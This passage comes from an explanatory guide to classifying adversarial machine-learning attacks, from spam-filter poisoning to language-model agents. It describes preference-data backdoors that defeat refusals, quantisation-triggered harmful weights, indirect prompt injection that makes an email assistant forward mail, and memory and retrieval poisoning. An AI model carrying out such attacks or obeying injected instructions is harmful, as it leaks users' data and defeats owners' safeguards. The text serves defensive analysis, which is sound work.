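| 2. Attacker moves | Choose *A_E* | Choose *A_T* and *A_E* |
| 3. Training distribution | *P_T* is fixed, and the attacker has no say in it | *A_T* produces *P_T* |
| 4. Training | Draw the data set *X* from *P_T* and compute *f* = *H*(*X*) | Same |
| 5. Evaluation distribution | *P_E* = *A_E*(*X*, *f*) | Same |
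| 6. Result | Draw inputs *E* from *P_E* and add up *C*(*x*, *f*(*x*), *y*) over *E* | Same |

The defender moves first, which matches the advice to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. *A_E* is a plan that takes the training data *X* and the model *f* and produces a distribution rather than individual messages, so it can exploit whatever weakness this model has. How much of *X* and *f* the plan can use depends on what the attacker knows. It may include probing, which means sending queries to the model to find out more, but an attacker who knows enough beforehand can do without this.

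The red herring attack shows why the causative game needs both procedures. *H* is Polygraph's conjunction learner. *A_T* puts the useless strings into the first copies of the worm, and *f* becomes a signature that requires them. *A_E* then releases copies without the strings, and *f* misclassifies them as benign. *A_T* alone would have gained the attacker nothing, because the filter catches any worm that still carries the strings. The attack that blocks normal mail needs no special *A_E*, because once the attack has corrupted the filter's training, legitimate senders supply the messages it misclassifies.

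The two games also require different tests. In the exploratory game the training data are clean, so a defender can hold some back to get a reliable estimate of performance on ordinary inputs. In the causative game the held-back data may also contain the attacker's examples, which can make that estimate wrong. Both games last a single round. Repeated play raises further questions that are part of testing against adaptive attackers.

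The other two axes determine the cost function *C* in the last step. For an integrity attack, *C* is high where *f*(*x*) = 0 and *y* = 1, meaning the model accepts harmful input. For an availability attack, *C* is high where *f*(*x*) = 1 and *y* = 0. In a targeted attack, *C* is high for a few inputs and close to zero elsewhere, while in an indiscriminate attack the cost is spread over many inputs.

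An "indiscriminate" attacker can have either of two goals. The attacker who blocks normal mail in general wants as many errors as possible, which an error rate measures well. The spammer with many variants needs only one error, and any variant will do. If a filter misses 1% of variants, independently of one another, a spammer who tries 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and one who tries 500 has a chance above 99%. Against this spammer, the defender should measure how many attempts it takes to find a variant that passes, because a low average miss rate can make the filter look safer than it is.

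### An order of questions

An analyst who meets an unfamiliar attack can place it by asking four questions in this order:

1. Does the attack work through the learner or its model? If it would succeed equally well against a system without one, ordinary security measures come first.
2. Does the harm depend on something the attacker did to training? If so, the attack is causative, and otherwise it is exploratory.
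3. What does the attacker get: harmful input accepted, legitimate use denied, or confidential information?
4. Would the attacker settle for a different victim or a different input? The more substitutes would do, the closer the attack is to the indiscriminate end.

The third question does not use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" because their meaning depends on the system. They suit spam filters and intrusion detectors, but in face recognition "positive" usually means a match, so a false positive lets an impostor in. Papernot and colleagues therefore count false positives in a face login as an integrity problem.

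A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants during training and uses later. For example, a malware detector might learn from files that its users submit. An attacker submits harmless programs that all contain an odd string of bytes, and the detector learns to treat the string as a sign that a file is harmless. The detector behaves normally for months. Then the attacker releases malware that contains the same string, called the trigger, and the detector accepts it.

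By the second question, the attack is causative, because the string would have had no effect without the planted files. The last step looks like evasion on its own, since the attacker alters a hostile file to get it past a finished model. This fits the definition Biggio and colleagues gave in their work on security evaluation, in which a causative attack may influence both the training data and the later inputs, whereas an exploratory attack affects only the later inputs. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, also class as causative a "trojan" attack in which the attacker retrains an existing model on extra data and produces the trigger along with it. In the terms of the game, *A_T* plants the string and *A_E* attaches it. The malware gets through because it has a planted feature, whereas the worm in the red herring attack gets through because it lacks one.

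The backdoor in this example violates integrity. On the specificity axis, it is targeted if the attacker means the trigger for one particular file, and close to indiscriminate if the trigger works on any malware. The classification matters because a defender who mistook the backdoor for evasion would test the model on altered malware instead of examining the training data, where the evidence is. Those tests would be unlikely to include the trigger string by chance.

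A stranger might also discover the trigger by probing and start to use it. This attack is exploratory because the stranger never touched training, even though it exploits the same weakness. Influence describes what an attacker does, and two attackers can exploit one flaw in different ways. Removing the planted files and retraining would fix this weakness but would not stop the stranger from probing for another, so the defender has to deal with the probing separately.

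An evasive input that later becomes training data is harder to place. Suppose a spammer disguises a message, the filter delivers it, and the filter then retrains on its own verdicts. The message evaded the filter when it arrived, and it is now a training example with the wrong label. The time of arrival does not decide its class. Biggio and colleagues count data that a system collects in operation for retraining as training data, and Papernot and colleagues point out that an attacker can slowly change an online learner with inputs sent at run time.

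In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues analysed a detector that accepts every point within a fixed distance of the average of its training data and retrains only on points it has accepted. The attacker wants it to accept a particular intrusion that lies outside this boundary, so they submit points at the boundary, on the straight line from the average to the intrusion. The detector accepts these points and retrains on them, which moves the average and the boundary slightly towards the intrusion, so the next points can lie further out. Barreno and colleagues called this a causative, targeted attack on integrity, although the current model accepts every input the attacker submits. Retraining only on accepted data slows the attack but does not prevent it.

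The disguised spam can do two harms, which are best classified separately. The message gets delivered through an exploratory attack, and the defender can measure this harm by the filter's miss rate before retraining. If more spam then gets through because the filter learned from the message, that is the result of a causative attack, which the defender can measure by comparing the filter before and after retraining. This second harm depends on how the message is labeled for retraining, not on whether the spammer planned it. If a user marks the message as spam before the filter retrains, the filter learns the disguise, which is how the filters in Lowd and Meek's experiment recovered.

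### What later authors mean by "exploratory"

The Berkeley papers and later ones use "exploratory" for different sets of attacks, partly because of the 2006 paper. It defined exploratory attacks as attempts to *discover information* about the learner, by probing or by offline analysis, but its table listed finding an intrusion that the learner permits, which is evasion. The 2010 definition replaced discovering information with exploiting misclassifications, and later papers have followed one idea or the other.

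| Source | Evasion | Extraction of a model or its data |
|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2010 | Exploratory | Exploratory, as a step towards evasion |
| Papernot and colleagues, introduction | Exploratory | "Oracle" attack |
| Papernot and colleagues, threat model | Exploratory | Exploratory |
| Li and colleagues | Exploratory if the attacker has to probe | Exploratory |
| Appel | "Exploitative" | Exploratory |

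Papernot and colleagues use "exploratory" in two ways in the same paper. Their introduction contrasts exploratory attacks, which induce a chosen output, with oracle attacks, which extract the model. Later, they use the word for every attack at inference time, when the model is in use, whether the attacker wants a wrong answer or information about the model. Li and colleagues associate the word with black-box attacks, where the attacker knows nothing about the model and must learn from its answers. They note that this leaves no obvious place for an attacker who evades a model with full knowledge of its parameters, because that attacker neither influences training nor needs to explore.

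Appel's division differs most from the original Berkeley one. She calls attacks exploratory if they are passive and aim to extract information, and exploitative if they aim to disrupt. Poisoning, backdoors, evasion and sponge attacks are therefore all exploitative. Model extraction is exploratory under both definitions. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a dishonest customer learning a good approximation of a proprietary model purely by querying it. Evasion, however, is exploratory under the Berkeley definition and exploitative under Appel's. A company that used Appel's definition with a defence checklist written for the Berkeley one might protect its model against theft and believe that it had dealt with exploratory attacks, while spam and malware still got through.

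Her split has some merit, since theft and evasion do different kinds of damage. The Berkeley scheme records that difference on another axis, as privacy versus integrity, and uses the influence axis to record whether the training data can be trusted. A defender needs to know this early to decide whether to inspect the training data or the inputs. When a paper calls an attack exploratory, it is safest to check in its description whether the attacker touched training and whether the attacker wanted an error or information.

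The meaning of "targeted" has also changed. Barreno and colleagues use it for attacks on a particular input, such as one email or file. Li and colleagues observe that deep-learning researchers usually apply it to the output, meaning that the attacker wants the model to return a particular wrong class. Barreno and colleagues didn't need that sense, because a filter with two possible outputs has only one wrong output for each input. An image classifier, however, may have a thousand classes. An attack that can make it label any photograph as an ostrich is targeted in the newer sense but indiscriminate in the older one.

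## Extend the classification to language models and agents

The 2010 classes assume a model with only two possible answers, and Barreno and colleagues warned that extending their analysis of errors to other models would not be straightforward. A language model writes free text. An agent, a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions it chooses, can also send email or run code. Most attacks on these systems still fit the old classes, but placing an attack on the influence axis now requires deciding whether material that a model reads or stores counts as training, which was seldom necessary for spam filters.

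### Training in stages, then a single context

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe a typical training process in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that has the same title as the 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues. In pre-training, the model learns to predict tokens in a huge amount of internet text, most of it low quality. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of good answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns which ones they prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

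Each stage starts from the weights, the numbers that the model has learned so far. If *θ_k* stands for the weights after stage *k*, *H_k* for the learning procedure and *X_k* for the data, including any preference data, then

$$\theta_k = H_k(\theta_{k-1}, X_k)$$

In the causative game of 2010, the attacker had one data set to corrupt. Here, an attacker can corrupt the data of any stage or give the developer of the next stage a tampered *θ_{k−1}*. Different organisations often carry out different stages, which makes such tampering easier.

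A language model's weights normally stay fixed during use. The model receives a context, a single sequence of text that may contain the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, retrieved documents, tool results and the conversation so far. Nothing in this sequence reliably separates instructions from data. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which a database executes text from a web form as a command.

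### Poisoned data and tampered weights

An attack on pre-training data is the easiest new case to classify. Some publishers of web-scale data sets distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change what developers download. If training on the new text makes the model summarise one company's reports incorrectly, the attack is causative, targeted and aimed at integrity. The attacker may need to change only a small part of the data, and every product built on the model can have the same fault.

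An attacker can also poison preference data, since developers collect it from many people. Suppose one contributor prefers the harmful answer whenever a request contains a certain odd word. The reward model learns to score compliance highly when the word appears, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to comply with such requests. Anyone who knows the word can then get past the model's refusals. The attack is causative because it uses training data to create this backdoor.

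An analyst can classify the violation by treating refusal as a binary decision. A harmful request that the model answers is a false negative, and a harmless request that it refuses is a false positive. The planted word causes false negatives, so it violates integrity. The defender can measure the damage by comparing refusal rates with and without suspected triggers.

Tampered weights fit the 2010 definitions less well. Barreno and colleagues considered attackers who either control training data or leave the model alone, and a supplier who edits the weights directly does neither. It still makes sense to call the attack causative, because the harm comes from how the model was made, and Li and colleagues did the same with trojans. But the analysis should record that the attacker changed weights, because a buyer who inspects only the fine-tuning data will find nothing wrong. Vassilev and colleagues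 cite research in which backdoors in a pre-trained model survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

Even testing the delivered model may not be enough. Many organisations quantise a model before running it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and computation. Researchers have made models that appear benign at full precision but become harmful after quantisation with widely used methods. The buyer triggers the fault by quantising the model, so the test has to use the quantised version.

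These are supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker reaches the system through something a supplier provides, such as data, a model or a plugin. The term describes the attacker's route but not the type of security violation, since a supplier's backdoor could leak secrets or disable a refusal.

### Instructions in the material a model reads

An attacker can target an assistant that reads and sends its owner's email by sending the owner a message with instructions to forward certain other messages to an outside address. When the owner asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant reads the attacker's message with the rest and may carry out the instructions. This is indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the system.

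The message does not change the weights, and if the assistant has stored nothing from it, deleting the message removes the problem. The attack is therefore exploratory. It violates privacy, but the 2011 definition is too narrow to cover it, because Huang and colleagues had in mind information about the learner and its training, and the stolen mail was part of neither. For an assistant with access to a mailbox, a privacy goal has to cover everything the assistant can read.

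The attack also breaks an assumption in the exploratory game, where the attacker chose the distribution of whole inputs and each input had a true label, harmful or benign. Here the owner writes a harmless request and the attacker supplies only part of the context. Refusing the request would be a mistake, since the assistant should summarise the mail and ignore the attacker's instructions. If a filter rejects the whole request whenever it finds an injection, an attacker can stop the assistant from working by sending suspicious email. It is more useful to count specific events, such as mail sent to an address the owner did not choose, and separately, how often the owner's task gets done.

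Indirect injection also adds examples of exploratory attacks on availability, a category that was nearly empty in the 2010 table. Vassilev and colleagues describe injected instructions for a model to finish a long task before it answers, or not to use its search tool. An attack can also become less specific as it proceeds. An injection might make an email assistant send similar messages to all the owner's contacts, whose assistants could do the same, so an attack that starts in one chosen inbox could spread much like a worm.

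*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), one of several attempts to organise this literature, covers 78 papers on attacks and defences. It sorts the attacks by whether people write the hostile text using rules of thumb or a program optimises it. That split helps a tester choose how to generate attacks, but it doesn't show what an attack damages. The review also found a shift from attacks that need full access to a bare model towards attacks on agents whose inner workings the attacker cannot see.

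### Stores and memories that outlast a conversation

Many systems look up documents before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can add a document to the collection can influence every answer for which the system retrieves it. The document may contain instructions, but false information may be enough. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack that used a single planted document to pursue several goals.

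Agents can also write to a long-term memory and consult it in later tasks. *SMSR* (2026), a paper on defending such memories, describes two attacks. In AgentPoison, the attacker plants entries designed to be retrieved when a request contains a trigger. The attack succeeded end to end in 62.6% of cases. In MINJA, the attacker needs no access to the memory store. Ordinary-looking queries cause the agent to store faulty reasoning, which it later retrieves as a worked example when serving other users. About 98% of attempts to inject these records succeeded.

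By the test used so far, these attacks are exploratory, because the weights stay the same. Yet the stored examples do much the same job as training data. Let *u* be a request, *r_t* the retrieval store at time *t* and *m_t* the agent's memory. The system then answers with

$$g_t(u) = f_\theta(u, r_t, m_t)$$

Corrupting *r_t* or *m_t* changes *g_t*, the rule that turns requests into answers, without changing *θ*. This can be hard to distinguish from corrupting training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier, an older kind of learner, is trained only by storing examples, and it labels a new input by looking up the most similar ones. Adding a bad example to its store is therefore plainly causative.

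The class therefore depends on what the analyst counts as the model.

| Attack | How long the change lasts | If the model is the weights | If the model is the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Until retraining on clean data | Causative | Causative |
| Tampered weights | Until someone replaces or repairs them | Causative | Causative |
| Instructions in one email | Usually one task | Exploratory | Exploratory |
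| Planted document in a retrieval store | Until someone removes it | Exploratory | Causative |
| Corrupted long-term memory | Until someone deletes or overwrites it | Exploratory | Causative |

Either choice can work if the analyst states it. Using the weights as the boundary shows what repair requires, because deleting a planted document fixes the system, but retraining the model while keeping the document does not. However, the label "exploratory" then doesn't show how long the attack lasts, so the analysis needs a separate entry for persistence. Suppose a service answers 10,000 questions a day and retrieves a planted document for one in 200. If every retrieval leads to a bad answer, the service gives 50 bad answers a day until somebody finds the document. Testing a fresh copy of the service with an empty document store would not reveal the attack.

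Corrupted memory also has to be measured in two steps, because the agent must first store the hostile material and later act on it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports both measurements for an attack called GhostWriter. Averaged over the agents and models tested, the hostile material entered memory 98% of the time, but the attack took effect only 60% of the time. Some of the gap arose because one combination of agent and model often asked for more information or called the wrong tool, so it failed at ordinary tasks as well. The averages are only a rough guide, because the experiment used one hostile payload per scenario, tried the later request once and included no active defence.

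*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), by contrast, starts its tests with memory that is already contaminated, so it does not test whether an attacker can plant the content. This overstates the risk very little when the storage rate is near 98%, but could overstate it greatly for an agent that checks what it writes to memory, because the test skips a check that might stop the attack. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

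### The NIST classification

The NIST report classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge. Systems are either predictive, such as spam filters, or generative, such as language models. The main division by stage, between training and deployment, largely replaces the influence axis. Corrupting a retrieval store falls on the deployment side because the report treats it as a form of indirect prompt injection.

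Attacks on predictive systems target availability, integrity or privacy. Attacks on generative systems can have a fourth objective, *misuse enablement*, which means getting around restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use. The usual example is a jailbreak, a prompt that overcomes a model's refusals. Someone attacking a predictive system may control training data, the model, later inputs or source code, or may only be able to send queries. The attacker may also be barred from setting labels. Someone attacking a generative system may control training data or the model, send queries, or have *resource control*, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box (full) through gray-box (partial) to black-box (minimal).

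Most of the classes fit on the Berkeley axes if privacy is added as a type of violation. In the table, *clean-label* means the attacker cannot choose the labels of poisoned examples. *Membership inference* reveals whether a record was in the training data, and *property inference* reveals facts about that data as a whole. Some classes have several objectives in the index.

| NIST class | Influence | Violation | Specificity | What the mapping loses |
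|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning, including clean-label | Causative | Availability or integrity | Usually indiscriminate | Control over labels, and the training stage |
| Targeted poisoning | Causative | Integrity | Targeted | The training stage |
| Backdoor poisoning, including clean-label | Causative | Integrity; also privacy in generative systems | Depends on the trigger | The need to control later inputs too |
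| Model poisoning | Causative in the wider sense | Integrity or availability | Either | That the data may be clean |
| Evasion, including black-box | Exploratory | Integrity | Either | The attacker's knowledge |
| Energy-latency (sponge) attacks | Exploratory | Availability | Usually indiscriminate | The resource used up |
| Model, data and prompt extraction; reconstruction; membership and property inference | Exploratory | Privacy | Either | Which secret leaks |
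| Direct prompting, including jailbreaks | Exploratory | Any; misuse counts as integrity | Either | That the attacker is the user |
| Indirect prompt injection, including misaligned outputs and leaks from users or connected resources | Exploratory | Any | Either | That the user is usually the victim |
| Fine-tuning circumvention | Causative | Misuse, counted as integrity | Usually indiscriminate | That the attacker may alter only a private copy |

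The most serious loss is the distinction between a malicious user and a victim. A jailbreak and an injected email can both fall in the exploratory integrity cell, but banning the user would stop an attacker in the first case and punish a victim in the second. Treating misuse as an integrity violation also obscures who is harmed, because someone who extracts dangerous instructions from a chatbot may harm outsiders but not the service or its other users. For these reasons, a defender of a language model should use NIST's objectives and capabilities, and add persistence.

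NIST's taxonomy, in turn, has no specificity dimension, although names such as "targeted poisoning" reflect the idea. An analyst still has to judge separately how specific an attack is. A smaller fault is that the index lists supply-chain attacks beside availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, although the supply chain is a route of attack and the others are objectives.

NIST (2025) planned annual updates when it released the report in March 2025, but its publication page still lists the 2025 edition. NIST replaced the PDF on 1 April to correct affiliations and improve figure descriptions. On 3 June, it noted an error on the first page of the attack index but deferred the correction to a future revision, so anyone copying categories from the index should check them against the chapters.

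### A catalogue of techniques

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, takes a different approach in ATLAS, its catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. ATLAS groups *techniques*, the attackers' methods, under *tactics*, their aims at particular steps. Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. Release 2026.07 of MITRE ATLAS (2026) has 16 tactics, from reconnaissance and initial access to exfiltration and impact. Each technique's entry states whether the technique applies to predictive, generative or agentic AI or to the enterprise around it, and how strong the evidence for its use is. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced the evidence rating, whose lowest level, "feasible", means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting.

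On the Berkeley axes, the attack on the email assistant is exploratory, targeted and aimed at privacy. With ATLAS, an analyst might instead record that the attacker searched the victim's technical blog to find out which model it used, obtained a similar public model, used it to prepare the hostile message, delivered the message and stole the mail. The axes have no class for most of these steps, because reading a blog, for example, does not yet attack the learner. But the defender might notice or interrupt the attack at any of them.

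ATLAS's tactics do not match the causative and exploratory classes. "AI Attack Staging" covers both poisoning a model and preparing inputs to fool it, and "Persistence" includes leaving poisoned training data behind. This does little harm because the catalogue is meant for tracing the course of an attack, not for classifying attacks by influence. MITRE (2026) used it to trace attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. The team mapped attack patterns to the catalogue and looked for chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on. In another project, MITRE wrote code to simulate attacks, beginning with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

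ATLAS is therefore better for reconstructing an incident or planning a rehearsal. The axes are better for checking whether an analysis has left out a whole kind of attack, because they show an empty cell even before anyone has invented a technique that belongs there. ATLAS, as a catalogue, has to grow as attackers find new methods. In September 2025 it had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, and it only gained "Lateral Movement", the tactic of moving from one part of a victim's AI environment to another, that October.

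### New axes for agents

Some recent work lists the places where an attacker can get in. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* holds the weights and the agent's surrounding software fixed and considers four: the user's request, outside material, memory, and *skills* (plugins or tools the agent can use). If the weights are the boundary, attacks through all four are exploratory, so the list separates attacks that the influence axis groups together. A poisoned skill from an outside supplier is also a supply-chain problem, even though the model itself is sound.

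Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, propose a fuller scheme based on 66 studies. They describe a threat by four sets of labels:

$$\mathcal{T} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{B}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{A} \rangle$$

*S* is the part of the system affected, such as memory or planning, and *B* is the trust boundary the attack crosses, for instance between an agent and a tool. *P* is the security property violated. These properties include confidentiality, availability, whether the agent still pursues its authorised goal, and whether its actions stay within its permissions. *A* is the set of agent arrangements in which researchers have tested the threat. For example, when one agent contaminates a memory that others share, *S* is memory, *B* is the boundary between agents, and *P* is the integrity of stored knowledge.

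The scheme captures the entry point and the misuse of an agent's authority, which the Berkeley axes miss. It allows several labels on each axis, which suits an attack that enters through a document and ends in an unauthorised payment. But the labels do not record the order of events, and Baek and colleagues deliberately leave persistence out of the axes and discuss it separately. *A* differs from the other axes because it describes what researchers have tested, and an attack may well work in an arrangement that nobody has tried.

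The scheme's size makes it harder to use. Its eight affected parts, seven boundaries and eight properties make 448 combinations, even with one label on each axis and *A* left out. The sample has only 66 studies, so an empty combination may be impossible, unstudied or outside the sample. Baek and colleagues found that the 22 attack studies with public code or data concentrated on reasoning, memory and tools, mostly in single agents, and they limit this finding to those studies. For a first analysis, it is easier to start with the twelve older classes and note how each attack gets in, what authority the agent has and how long the corrupted material stays.

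## Estimate the damage from corrupted training data

Once an analyst has classed an attack as causative, the next step is to estimate how much damage a given amount of contamination can do, meaning the share or number of training examples that the attacker controls. Mathematical results bound the damage under stated assumptions, and experiments measure it for particular systems. Most of this work measures contamination as a share of the data, but experiments on language models suggest that the number of examples predicts the damage better for some attacks.

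### A limit for every learner

In 1993 Kearns and Li proved a bound for learning from data that an attacker has partly corrupted. As Barreno and colleagues summarised it in 2006, a learner that has to keep its error rate within ε can in general succeed only if the attacker's share β of the training examples satisfies

$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For an error rate of 5% the limit is about 4.8%, and for 1% it is about 0.99%.

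A small example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose all mail consists of copies of two messages: A, which makes up 95% and is known to be legitimate, and B, which makes up 5% and which the learner must classify from its training data. Of 1,050 training examples, 1,000 are honest and include about 50 copies of B with the right label. The attacker uses the other 50, which are 4.8% of the total, to submit B with the wrong label. The training data now contains 50 copies of B labelled "spam" and 50 labelled "legitimate", and it would look the same if B's true label were the opposite. The learner can therefore only guess, and a wrong guess gives it an error rate of 5%. Collecting more data doesn't help as long as the attacker keeps the same share.

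The bound assumes that the attacker chooses both the inputs and their labels and knows the true labels. It also assumes that the learner must handle any distribution of inputs, including awkward ones like this, and has no other evidence about B. With a single copy of B whose label it could trust, the learner could label B correctly. The attack is impossible without control over the labels.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee the error rate once the corrupted share of the training data exceeds this limit. A particular learner may still fail at a lower share, as SpamBayes did at 1%.

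The example also matters for targeted attacks, because the attacker only had to match the number of honest examples of the one message in dispute. If B made up one in a million messages, about one false copy per million would be enough to make the learner guess. The overall error rate would hardly change, but B might be the message the attacker cared about.

### Moving a detector step by step

The 2006 paper also calculated the effort needed to attack the self-retraining outlier detector described earlier, a sphere of fixed radius *R* around the average of its training data. The attacker moves the sphere towards an intrusion by submitting points at its edge.

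Let *M_i* be the total number of attack points after round *i*. At the start of the round, *M_{i−1}* points have their average at the centre, and the attacker adds the rest at distance *R*. The average then moves by

$$R\left(1 - \frac{M_{i-1}}{M_i}\right)$$

In the simplest version, the detector has no clean data, so the first attack point alone moves the average by a full radius. Adding up *T* rounds gives the total distance in radii:

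$$D = T - \sum_{i=2}^{T} \frac{M_{i-1}}{M_i}$$

To get far, the attacker needs the ratios in the sum to be small. But they multiply to 1/*M*, where *M* is the final number of points, so making one smaller makes another larger. For a fixed product, the sum is smallest when all the ratios are equal. The best plan is therefore to multiply the total by the same factor in every round, and solving for *M* gives the minimum effort:

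$$M \ge \left(\frac{T-1}{T-D}\right)^{T-1}$$

To move the sphere three radii in 4 rounds, the attacker needs at least 27 points. In 10 rounds the bound is about 9.6, and without a time limit it falls to *e*^(*D*−1), or about 7.4. The plan for 4 rounds adds 1, 2, 6 and then 18 points. The 18 points in the last round move the average only as far as the 2 points in round two did, because they are averaged with all the earlier points. An attacker with plenty of time would add one point per round and, because points come in whole numbers, would need 11 to cover three radii. That is less than half the number needed in 4 rounds, so a detector that retrains rarely is somewhat harder to move.

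These numbers are tiny because the attacker supplies all the data. If the detector starts with *N* clean points, the bound becomes

$$M \ge N\left(e^{D} - 1\right)$$

With 1,000 clean points, an attacker needs at least 19,086 attack points to move the sphere three radii and 1,718 to move it one radius. Moving it a tenth of a radius takes only about 105. A defender can use these figures to find the most exposed intrusions. A modest attack can get an intrusion 1.1 radii from the average accepted, but the detector is almost safe from one at four radii. Shrinking the sphere puts every intrusion more radii from the average, but the detector will then reject more normal data.

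Barreno and colleagues left one realistic case for later work, in which honest data keep arriving during the attack. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the newly accepted points, and the honest ones still have their old average. If the sphere has moved a distance *d*, each honest point pulls it back by an amount proportional to *d*, and each attack point pulls it forward by an amount proportional to *R*. The two pulls balance when

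$$d = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\,R$$

An attacker with 10% of the accepted data can move the sphere only about 0.11 radii, however long the attack lasts. Moving it a full radius requires half of the accepted data. The calculation ignores random variation and assumes that the detector keeps accepting the honest points. If the sphere moves far enough to exclude some of them, the attacker's share of the accepted data rises and these limits no longer hold.

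### Ten emails in a thousand

Barreno and colleagues measured their two attacks on SpamBayes with a public collection of 92,189 emails, some of them from the archives of the energy company Enron. They built sample inboxes that were half spam, added attack messages correctly labeled as spam to the training data, and tested the filter on other mail.

The broad attack, called the *dictionary attack*, had three versions. The optimal version contains every word that could occur in an email. Nobody could send such a message, so it serves as an upper limit on the damage. The second uses the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a system of online discussion groups, and the third uses the dictionary of the spelling checker Aspell. The table shows the results for inboxes of about 1,000 messages with 1% contamination, or about ten emails.

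| Attack | Legitimate mail accepted | Legitimate mail marked "unsure" | Legitimate mail marked as spam | Spam marked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| Aspell | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Optimal | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The Usenet list did more harm than the English dictionary because it includes the slang and misspellings that people use in email. The last column shows that the filter caught more spam after each attack, so an owner who monitored only missed spam would think the filter had improved.

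The damage also depends on what users do with mail marked "unsure". Under the Aspell attack, users who read all of it lose 12% of their legitimate mail, while those who ignore it lose about a third.

Ten emails can do this because most words are rare. Suppose an inbox has 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages, and a word occurs in two of the legitimate ones and in no spam. Before smoothing, a word's SpamBayes score is its frequency in spam divided by the sum of its frequencies in spam and in legitimate mail, so this word scores 0. After ten attack messages, it occurs in 10 of 510 spam messages and its score rises to 0.83. The score of a common word that occurs in 200 spam and 300 legitimate messages rises only from 0.40 to 0.41. Any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in the next email, but most emails contain several rare words, and the dictionary attack has changed the scores of nearly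 all rare words.

For the narrow attack, or *focused attack*, the experiment varied the share of the expected email's words that the attacker guessed correctly. The results are averages over 35 target emails, again at 1% contamination.

| Share of words guessed | Target accepted | Target marked "unsure" | Target marked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
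| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 14% | 86% |

Guessing half the words kept about 94% of the target emails out of the inbox, although the filter marked most of them "unsure". The words the attacker failed to guess became slightly *less* suspicious because they were now missing from more spam, but this drop was too small to offset the rise for the guessed words. A company bidding against a rival could probably guess much of the rival's email, such as the names of the project and the people involved.

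Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, repeated the dictionary attack on a filter trained on 10,000 messages. The filter became unusable after 101 attack emails, again 1%. An inbox ten times as large contains about ten times as many legitimate uses of each rare word, so the attacker has to send more messages to outweigh them. So for this filter, the contaminated share of the training data is a reasonable measure.

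He also found real emails that looked like these attacks. They contained many rare words and no sales pitch, and a filter trained on them would probably learn to associate those words with spam. These emails are weak evidence that anyone was poisoning filters on purpose, because spammers also add unusual words to get past filters.

### Traffic that grows a little every week

The amount of junk traffic is the natural measure of contamination in the attack on the backbone-traffic detector. The detector uses principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which traffic on all the links varies most. It treats variation in these directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much variation falls outside them. Junk traffic on the target route adds to the variation there, so the detector comes to treat that variation as normal. As mentioned earlier, one training week with 10%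 extra traffic was enough to raise the share of missed floods to 28%.

A sudden 10% increase may attract attention. The attacker can instead start with a small amount of junk and increase it each week. Each week the detector retrains on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it flagged, but the junk that got through makes it less likely to flag the next week's junk. Nelson compared weekly increases of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The two faster schedules made the detector miss many more floods within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to do the same damage but were harder to notice.

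After ten weeks, an attacker who increases the junk by 15% a week sends about four times as much as at the start, while one who increases it by 1% a week sends only about a tenth more. The best plan against the sphere also uses a constant growth factor, for a similar reason. Each step has to be small enough for the current model to accept and large enough to outweigh what the model has already learned. An evaluation that covers only one retraining cycle will miss this attack, so the defender has to simulate as many cycles as the attacker could plausibly wait.

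Average damage can also hide a weak spot. Nelson found that the detector was especially easy to evade on traffic between Chicago and Los Angeles. The detector already treated almost all variation on that route as normal, so it had little to flag during a flood there. A defender of such a network should report the miss rate for each route as well as the average.

### Number or share?

Until recently, researchers who studied the poisoning of language models also assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1%. This assumption made large models look hard to poison. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, far more than most attackers could plant unnoticed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as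 the training data grow.

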